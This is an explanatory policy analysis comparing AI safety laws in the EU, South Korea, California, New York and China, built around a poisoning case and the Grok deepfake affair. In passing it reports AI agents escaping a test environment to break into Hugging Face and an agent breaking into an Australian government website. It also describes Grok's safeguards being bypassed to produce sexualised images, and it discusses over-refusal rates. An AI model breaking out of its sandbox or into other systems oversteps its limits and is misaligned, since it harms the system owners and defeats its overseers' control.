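Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, six days before the first man died in Gangbuk. At the time, the ministry considered neither ChatGPT nor Naver's HyperCLOVA X, which gave a reporter similar answers, to be high-performance AI. A model does not need frontier capability to explain that an overdose can kill, so changing the compute threshold would do little to prevent such a case.

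A higher tier might not have made much difference either, because the duties there concern much larger harms. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also disregards information that is publicly available in similar form. Even a serious computer crime can fall below these thresholds. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead.

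Defenders of these tiers can answer that the tiers leave out ordinary crime on purpose. Risk assessments and outside tests are expensive, and requiring them of only a few companies lets a small regulator check the work properly. These assessments and tests are also most valuable for disasters so large that no court could compensate the victims. Murder is already a crime, and the victim's family can sue. A tier that covered every model able to explain the dangers of a medicine would include nearly every chatbot, along with the small companies the thresholds are meant to spare.

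This defence is convincing for the costliest duties, but it depends on other laws dealing adequately with ordinary crime, and courts have not yet decided whether providers owe anything to the victims of their users. If legislators wanted a tier for such crimes, public reach would be a better trigger than compute. The number of poisoners who consult a chatbot probably depends more on how many people use it than on how capable it is. The EU already uses reach as a trigger in the Digital Services Act, and ChatGPT's search function has met the Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users.

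## Duties to assess risk and to document safeguards

A process duty requires a company to carry out set steps, such as assessing risks, testing a product and documenting safeguards, whatever the outcome. Restaurants, for example, must keep a food-safety plan. An inspector can penalise an owner who has no plan even if no customer has fallen ill, and following the plan does not guarantee that none will. The EU, South Korea, California and New York impose mostly process duties on providers of AI models in their highest regulatory tiers.

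### How a provider can comply while crimes continue

No safeguard stops every dangerous request. If users send a model a million such requests in a year and it refuses 99% of them, it still answers 10,000. A provider that has measured this failure rate, judged the remaining risk acceptable and recorded its reasons may have fully met a process duty.

The assessment may also not cover the crime that a user commits. A company can spend months on legally required tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons without testing whether it helps someone poison a spouse.

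Legislators require companies to assess risk and document safeguards partly because there is no agreement on how safe a general-purpose model should be, or on how to measure it. These duties let a regulator check, before anyone gets hurt, whether a company has run its tests, and they require the company to look for dangers it might prefer to ignore. The main objection is that a company can produce the documents without changing its product much, especially if it also decides what counts as safe enough.

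### Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform those companies, unless the models pose systemic risk.

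Article 53 barely addresses misuse. The provider's documentation must include its acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model, but the article does not require the provider to enforce it.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
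- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from the model's use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

A systemic risk is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to interests such as public health and safety, and it must be able to spread at scale. According to a recital, misuse affects the size of these risks. Providers must therefore consider criminal misuse, but only for harm on that scale, and a single poisoning falls far short of it.

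### The Code of Practice step by step

Article 55 gives little detail about how to do any of this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A 2026 notice from South Korea's AI Safety Institute, *Korean Guide to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose providers. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it agrees to write down its approach in a framework and then follow these steps for each model:

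1. **Identify risks.** The provider must always examine four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for other systemic risks.
2. **Set acceptance criteria.** The provider defines levels of each risk, usually by what the model can do, and explains which levels it will accept. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model.
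3. **Test.** The provider evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Qualified outside evaluators must also test it, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find any.
4. **Mitigate.** The provider adds safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations or releasing the model to a few trusted users first. If a risk is still unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead with the release.
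5. **Report.** The provider sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must update the report when those reasons no longer hold.

The provider itself makes the judgement in the second step, although the AI Office can challenge it. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, reach different conclusions about releasing them, and both comply.

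The third step can include human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found only two documents that mention this kind of test, the Code and a British government paper on evaluation. Such a test would be relevant to the Gangbuk case, but ordinary poisoning is not among the four specified risks, so a provider could follow the Code without measuring uplift for it.

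### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta must still comply with Article 55, because the Code is only one way of showing compliance. The Korean institute notes that a provider that does not use the Code may face a heavier burden of proof. Signing it does not guarantee a favourable decision. Schwab and colleagues point out that only an official European technical standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act removed the Commission's power to make such a code binding on everyone.

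Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo report in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act Begins in Earnest* (2026) that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. Among the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in eleven jurisdictions, only the Commission's AI Office could act on its own findings. No fine against a model provider appears to have become public by early December, though the office could be requesting information confidentially.

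### South Korea's safety duty

Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act requires a company with high-performance AI to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Jie reports that officials called this a world first, but the EU's comparable duties had applied since August 2025.

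The ministry published guidelines on the day the act took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, they cover "reasonably foreseeable risks", which could include some crimes. Andrew Eichen (2026), in an article for the privacy association IAPP, writes that under the guidelines developers should use research, past incidents and adversarial testing to look for potential misuse, and update the assessment every quarter. A group independent of the development and marketing teams should do the assessment. After adding a safeguard, the developer should repeat the assessment to see whether the safeguard worked.

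The developer must file its documentation within three months of determining that a system is covered, and within one month of a change that increases the risk. Responsibility can also pass to a company that substantially modifies someone else's system, for example through fine-tuning that changes its risks. A company that removed a covered model's refusal training could plausibly fall under this rule. The EU's test for modified models is instead based mainly on how much computation the modification used.

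These guidelines are not binding, but the ministry intends to set binding details in a separate notice. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a September 2025 draft of the notice gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. A later draft shortened this to 24 hours. The notice was still not final on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone it. An expert group was reviewing the whole act, and the BSA argued that companies might have to build compliance systems for rules that would soon change.

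The BSA also objected to the definition of a safety incident. Under the draft, an incident occurs when a malfunction of the AI "or the like" causes a risk to materialise or seriously endangers the public. The risks include violations of any basic right, and Korea's constitution protects many. The BSA feared that companies would report trivial errors, or assess fewer risks so that fewer events would count as incidents. The second concern is serious because assessing fewer risks would undermine the assessment itself.

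The BSA's proposed remedy, to start the deadline only when a company has confirmed that an incident occurred, would reward companies for investigating slowly.

The notice may affect few companies even if the ministry adopts it, because the conditions for high-performance AI are strict. The Korean guidelines come closer to covering ordinary crime than the EU's Code does, since they mention misuse in general and treat physical harm from an AI's output as a possible incident. But they do not apply to a chatbot below the threshold, however many people use it.

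In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Sangchul Park (2026) argues that another part of the ministry's rulemaking turned an act meant to protect everyone whom AI affects into one that mainly protects users. The criticism largely concerns the rules for high-impact AI, but it is relevant to crime because the victim is often not a user. The men in Gangbuk, for example, were not using the chatbot. A presidential council has called for amendments to the act.

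### Labels under Article 31

Far more companies have to comply with Article 31, which requires transparency. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that businesses must tell people in advance when a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and label generated content. Eichen adds that these duties fall on the company that offers the product to users, even if another company developed the model. For most content, a hidden watermark is enough if the user also gets a readable notice once. Realistic fake images, sound and video always need a notice that people can perceive.

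Labels can make some crimes harder. A fraudster who needs a convincing fake video of a company director must remove the label or use a service that ignores the law. But telling Kim that she was talking to an AI would not have protected anyone, and Article 31 does not require providers to refuse dangerous requests or check what users do with the output.

Companies still have trouble applying the AI Basic Act. By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries about the act, 212 of them about transparency (Jo Byeo-ri, 2026, *Gaps in Interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act*).

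### Published frameworks in California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what level of capability would concern it, which safeguards it uses and how it protects its models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

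The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company writes its own framework and must then follow it, so an ambitious framework is easier to breach than a vague one. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets the incentive to be vague, because journalists, customers and competitors can compare them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Kim Dong-won's *Frontier AI Comes under Regulation* (2026) lists this protection for employees among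 the law's main features. It may be the best check on a company that does not do what its documents say.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must exceed the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and arise in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

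The definition therefore covers murder only where the model acts largely by itself and the harm is enormous. It does not cover a case where a person asks a chatbot for advice and then kills someone. It would also exclude a hundred separate poisonings, because victims are counted per incident.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The legislature's original version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the amended act largely adopts California's definitions. Kim Dong-won's *Serious Incidents Must Be Reported within 72 Hours* (2026) reports that New York has started preparing to supervise developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to register with the state and publish their safety policies. California has no comparable registration requirement.

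### Pre-emption and the federal proposals

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Park recounts that in 2025 the Trump administration tried to use a budget bill to block state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. Congress had not done so by early December 2026.

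Three proposals in Congress would add federal rules and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
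| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

None of the three proposals is law. The MONITOR Act would change the system most, because developers would need the government's permission instead of deciding for themselves whether a risk was acceptable. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its liability rule seems better suited to an AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own than to a chatbot that answers a criminal's question.

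### What twenty jurisdictions require

The EU and Korea are unusual in imposing binding safety duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a rule as absent only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

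The 101 relevant documents found by 30 July 2026 contain 382 provisions. Of these, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

Evaluation is the clearest example of the gap. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, but only six are binding. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves, and most specify a type of test but not what counts as a pass. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority, so few risk assessments leave the organisation that wrote them.

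The paper concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but elsewhere it counts Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. That is inconsistent, but the conclusion is roughly right, because Article 30 only requires businesses to make an effort to obtain certification before offering high-impact AI.

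Schwab and colleagues otherwise treat Korea as an exception because, apart from the EU, it is the only jurisdiction they studied whose own legislation ties a definition and a compute threshold to binding duties on developers. But the Korean act does not mention any catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons, and neither the act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting rule they found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

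The study covers only places that host no frontier developer, so its 22% figure does not cover American or Chinese law. The researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. None of them read Korean fluently, and they relied on AI-assisted translation and expert checks. They studied legal texts, not behaviour. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order, which a count based only on legal texts would miss.

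### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are supposed to show regulators what the earlier assessments missed. A useful reporting rule has to specify who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to a company that fails to report.

| Rule | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, including one death | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories, depending on the harm | Fine |
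| South Korea, draft notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | A malfunction "or the like" that causes a risk to materialise or seriously endangers the public | 24 hours, with further reports 7 and 15 days after the first | Corrective order, then a fine for ignoring it |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in an emergency | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Civil penalty for large developers |
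| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Civil penalty |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Usually the provincial cyberspace authority | A significant cybersecurity incident | 4 hours for most network operators | Penalties under cybersecurity law |

The Chinese rules concern damage to networks and data, so a chatbot's answer to a poisoner would not normally trigger them. China controls what chatbots write mainly through content testing before launch. In Korea, the ministry is withholding fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US government trade guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

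The two laws differ more in which incidents they cover than in their deadlines. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm such as a death. According to the BSA's summary, California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents as the theft or alteration of a model's parameters that leads to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. SB 53 can therefore leave out serious events, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

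If the Gangbuk deaths had happened in the EU, OpenAI might have had to report each one within ten days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT had worked normally and that Kim's crime was not an incident of the AI system. SB 53 would not require a report, and the draft Korean notice would require one only for high-performance AI.

A report would have come too late for the victims, and it might not have given the authorities much new information, since the police found the chats on Kim's phone and could have informed a regulator themselves. Reports are more useful when the company is the first to know, as it often is when an AI agent misbehaves. Kim Dong-won's article on frontier regulation describes such a case in Australia, where OpenAI told the government in September that one of its agents had broken into a government website. The government considered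 the disclosure inadequate and now plans to make incident reports and independent evaluations compulsory.

Reports could also reveal a pattern across many small cases, but the present rules are poorly designed for this. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining reports from different providers. They cite research by Gomez and colleagues, which found that SB 53 has no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. A Korean newspaper compared ChatGPT and HyperCLOVA X and got similar answers about dangerous doses, but no regulator was required to make that comparison.

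## Duties to keep forbidden outputs from appearing

A result duty requires a company to make sure that a given output or use does not occur, or that it stops. If the law requires a restaurant to keep a food-safety plan, that is a process duty. A ban on selling spoiled meat is a result duty, and an inspector only has to find the meat. Result duties for AI services come in three forms:

- A blocking duty requires a provider to keep its model from producing a class of output, such as obscene pictures, whoever asks for it.
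- A takedown duty requires a service to remove a particular item after somebody reports it.
- A tool ban forbids companies to offer a product made for producing the forbidden material, such as an app that undresses people in photos.

Blocking duties are the hardest to meet, because no model refuses every forbidden request. Takedown duties are easier to meet, but they work only if somebody sees the item and complains, which rarely happens with an answer in a private chat. Tool bans suit products with a single purpose and are harder to apply to general-purpose models. China relies mainly on blocking and the United States on takedown, while the EU added a tool ban in 2026.

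### What Chinese services must not generate

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) sets out China's blocking duty. It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". It also forbids endangering other people's physical or psychological well-being. These rules bind users as well as providers.

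Parts of Article 4 are closer to process duties. For example, a provider only has to take effective measures to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report to the authorities. An ordinary takedown rule has no equivalent of the duty to correct the model. Unlike a website that has deleted a post, a chatbot can produce the same content again for the next person who asks.

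Article 14 applies only after the provider discovers the content. But the Measures make the provider responsible as the content's producer, so not knowing about an illegal answer is a poor defence. If no other statute sets a penalty, regulators can warn the provider or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### The tests behind the Chinese rules

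*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) gives figures for how often a model may fail, which Article 4 does not. It is known as TC260-003, after the national cybersecurity standards committee that issued it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. It comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

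Both documents list the same 31 risks and use the same figures:

| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

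The provider must update the banks at least once a month. The first test counts only the model's raw output, so a provider cannot pass by filtering what an unsafe model produces.

The figures still hold, but their legal status has changed. The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the two refusal rates are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard as a whole is also recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. Providers still have good reason to follow it, because it supports the filing procedure required for most public chatbots. The English translation's editors at Georgetown University's CSET doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

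The new standard is also more flexible about users who enter illegal or unhealthy information. The 2024 document required a provider to take measures such as suspending service when a user did so three times in a row or five times in a day. Now the provider chooses the number and announces it.

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk in the 2,000-question bank |
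|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 |

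Little of this list concerns violent crime. The first group includes promoting terrorism and promoting violence, but three of its eight risks are political: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. Help with a poisoning would probably count as endangering another person's health. The test requires only 20 of its 2,000 questions to cover that risk, so a model could fail all 20 and still pass easily.

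The bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only the first two groups. A provider can therefore meet the 95% refusal rate without testing any questions about poisoning. The 2024 document urged providers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the 2025 standard does not have the chapter of general provisions that contained this warning.

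China's blocking duty is also less absolute than Article 4 suggests, because a model can pass these tests even if one answer in ten contains a listed risk. The questions are meant to provoke such answers, so ordinary users would see far fewer. Passing does not excuse an illegal answer that the provider later discovers.

### The draft law on preventing cybercrime

A bill from China's Ministry of Public Security would pay more attention to crime. The ministry published the draft Law on Cybercrime Prevention and Control (2026) on 31 January and took comments until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. Three of its 68 articles would give companies specific duties concerning AI:

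- Article 40 would require providers of generative AI to detect, prevent and block the use of their services for spreading rumours and other illegal information, or for insult and defamation.
- Article 41 would require online services and makers of smart devices to look for AI-generated material without a label, and to remove or label it.
- Article 42 would require AI providers to detect, prevent and block users' illegal activities, including the mass production of malicious code, and to keep records and report to the police. Network operators would also have to assess the risk of crime before launching new technology.

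The ordinary fine for failing to carry out these duties would be 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000). In serious cases it would rise to 5 million yuan, and the authorities could close the service or revoke its licence. Responsible managers could be fined up to 200,000 yuan each.

Article 42 covers all illegal activity, not just cybercrime, so it could apply to a user who asks a chatbot for help with a murder. It would require providers to "take measures", so a company whose reasonable measures failed could argue that it had complied. Under Article 63, a company that neglects its duties would owe damages, according to its fault, to people who suffer losses from cybercrime. The draft defines cybercrime as crime that targets networks or is committed mainly through them, which probably excludes a poisoning carried out with a chatbot's advice.

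Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), objected that the bill went far beyond legitimate concerns and threatened human rights. The AI provisions partly support this view, because Article 40 treats rumours much as Article 42 treats malicious code.

The bill is not law. MLex (2026) reported in May that the State Council, China's cabinet, was preparing to submit it to the legislature. It was not among the bills that a legislative spokesman listed on 30 October for the next session of the legislature's standing committee, according to People's Daily.

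In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft that would expand the basic regulation on internet services from 27 articles to 94 and add duties on generative AI from other rules (MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026)). Later that month, it proposed that platforms detect, block and log online harassment, including abuse made with AI (The Next Web's *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (2026)).

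### The Grok image affair

In the winter of 2025–26, the United States, the EU and South Korea all had to respond to misuse of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X could tag Grok under somebody's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly in reply. Image generation on X opened to all users in December 2025, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. People were soon giving Grok instructions such as "Remove her clothes".

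ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* cites a complaint alleging that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that 41% to 65% of them were sexualised. That would be roughly 1.8 to 2.9 million images. Both percentages are estimates from samples, the lower by the New York Times and the higher by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Neither measures how many images were illegal, because a sexualised image may show an invented person or someone who consented.

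xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, at first by limiting it to paying subscribers on X. That left the tool available to anyone willing to pay. About a week later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after these changes still obtained sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

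The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it introduced Grok's functions in the EU. This is a process duty, so X could be in breach even if Grok had produced few illegal images. Ireland's data protection authority began a separate inquiry in February.

Paris prosecutors extended a criminal investigation of X to include the sexual deepfakes. They searched the company's Paris office on 3 February and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. France punishes individuals for publishing such images without consent, but to hold the company or its managers responsible, prosecutors must still connect them to the offence.

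South Korea's media regulator asked X in January to explain how it would protect minors from sexual material made with Grok. The country's privacy regulator began a preliminary check of whether Grok had broken data protection law, though neither step was a penalty.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop producing the images. KQED's summer report on the private litigation mentions the Californian and European investigations but no outcome from either.

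Private lawsuits include a proposed class action in federal court in San José. Three of its four plaintiffs are X users who say Grok altered photos they had posted in the first days of January. One found at least six altered images of herself within two days. The fourth says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. He did not share them on X, so no other user could see and report them there.

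xAI wants to move the case to Texas, where X's terms of use tell users to sue. It has also asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case during related federal criminal proceedings. The plaintiffs reply that xAI has not shown they agreed to those terms. On 30 July the court let them keep using pseudonyms because it considered their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Gina Kim reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

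Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has sued in New York, calling Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed". The three Tennessee teenagers whose case Miller describes say Grok turned their photos into child sexual abuse material. No court appears to have ruled in these suits on whether xAI is liable. It is also undecided whether Section 230 protects Grok's output.

Most of these proceedings rely on general rules about risk, data protection and defective products, because few laws in force that January directly required providers to prevent their models from making such pictures.

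### Three laws on sexual deepfakes

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty.

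The Act covers platforms that mainly carry content from users, which includes X but probably not a separate chatbot app. It defines intimate images as those that show nudity or sexually explicit conduct. The plaintiff in the complaint that ABA Journal cites says Grok put her in a revealing bikini, so X would probably not have to remove that picture. The Act also does not make it a crime to create an image and keep it.

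The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. It also bans systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use. Parliament and Council negotiators announced their agreement on the ban on 7 May, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

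The part about safety measures matters most for general-purpose models. It would be very hard to prove that xAI built Grok for undressing people, but a regulator could argue that xAI released it without reasonable protection. A provider with good safeguards would not break the rule just because one user got past them. The ban therefore requires providers of these models to take reasonable care, but not to prevent every forbidden output.

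South Korea relies on criminal law. Article 14-2 of its special act on sexual crimes punishes anyone who edits a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could cause sexual arousal or shame. The maximum sentence is seven years. In 2024 the National Assembly dropped the requirement that the offender meant to distribute the result, and made possessing or watching such material a crime.

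| | United States | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Platforms remove reported images within 48 hours; publishing them is a crime | Companies may not offer systems made for such images, or systems without reasonable safeguards against them | Making, spreading, possessing or watching the images is a crime |
| Images covered | Nudity or explicit sexual conduct | Intimate parts or explicit sexual activity; child sexual abuse material | Anything that could cause sexual arousal or shame |
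| Does it cover an image nobody shares? | No | Yes, because the rule applies to the system | Yes |
| Main target | Platforms and people who publish | Companies that offer or use the system | People who make or use the images |

Korean law covers the widest range of pictures, possibly including the bikini image. But it is aimed at the person who asks for the picture, so a prosecutor would normally have to treat the provider as that person's accomplice.

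### South Korea's proposals on AI users

Korean politicians and regulators have proposed duties specifically for AI services. In June 2026 the lawmaker Cho In-cheol introduced two bills on children (Park Soo-hyung, *Cho In-cheol Proposes AI Safety Package for Children*, 2026). One would add children to the vulnerable groups that the government must consider in its AI policy. The other would amend the Network Act to require chatbot providers to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent, and limit a child's use if the parent asks. Providers would also have to set up a system for reporting dangers such as suicide, drug abuse and sexual exploitation, and to remove those dangers.

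That last requirement resembles a result duty, but it protects the child using the chatbot rather than the victims of a user's crime.

The media regulator is planning a broader law to protect AI users. According to Park Soo-hyung's *Media Regulator to Draft an AI User Protection Act* (2026), the law would let people refuse AI services, require clear terms of use, and set up a way to settle disputes. The regulator would also evaluate how well companies protect their users.

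At a National Assembly forum on 30 November, participants were still debating what such a law should contain (Nam Hyuk-woo, *Lee Ju-hee Promises Effective Protection from AI Risks*, 2026). Kwon Eun-jung, a professor at Gachon University, argued that deleting illegal content works for public posts but not for AI services, where harm can build up in private conversations. Kwon wants the state to set minimum standards in law, with companies and users working out the details.

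At the forum, the lawyer Kim Ha-na proposed requiring providers to keep records of conversations and give users access to them, and making it easier for victims of high-risk services to prove fault. Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor in Seoul, called for specific duties of care so that developers and suppliers can face criminal liability when a malfunction causes deaths or serious injuries. Under her proposal, prosecutors in a case like Gangbuk would first have to show that a true answer about medicines was a malfunction.

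Industry representatives warned that a new law could duplicate existing ones. Oh Byoung-il, who heads a digital rights group, said age checks could invade every user's privacy. The National Assembly does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December.

### Questions with innocent and criminal uses

Blocking works best when almost nobody has a lawful reason to want the output. If a provider refuses to undress people in photos, an adult who wanted such a picture of themselves loses little. The refusal also prevents the harm, because the image itself hurts the victim.

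A ban on telling users that too much of a medicine can kill would do far more damage. It would have kept that answer from Kim So-young in January, but also from a parent whose child had just swallowed a packet of tablets.

The Chinese standard is unusual in limiting excessive refusals as well as dangerous answers. But the test questions that a model should answer are mostly about China's political system, culture and history, and about topics such as sex, age and occupation. Only 20 of the 500 questions must be about health, and those need not concern medicines. A model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would be within the limit, with a refusal rate of 4%.

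The 5% limit is also generous for medical questions. If a million people each asked a chatbot a harmless question about their medicines and it refused 5% of the questions, 50,000 people would go without an answer. Some would ask a pharmacist instead, but others might guess. An effective test would need a separate set of medical questions with its own limit.

Legislators could reduce the damage by forbidding a narrower class of answers, such as instructions for secretly drugging someone. Such a rule would cover the murder plan that James Gates says ChatGPT wrote for his wife. It would have blocked less in the Gangbuk case, because Kim asked what was dangerous and whether it could kill, without asking for a plan. Even her question about drug tests is something an employee with a prescription might ask before a workplace screening.

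A provider could also have its model give only part of an answer. If a user asks about mixing two medicines, the model could warn that the combination can be fatal and advise calling a doctor or a poison centre, without giving amounts. This would protect most patients and give a poisoner less information about the dose, but Kim would still have learned that her drinks could kill.

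## Enforcement against foreign developers

A country can forbid a chatbot to give certain answers and still be unable to stop a company on another continent from giving them. Lawyers separate three powers that a state may have over a foreign company:

- Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make law for the company's conduct, including conduct abroad.
- Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of the state's courts to hear a case against the company.
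- Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make the company obey, for example by searching its office, seizing its money or closing its service.

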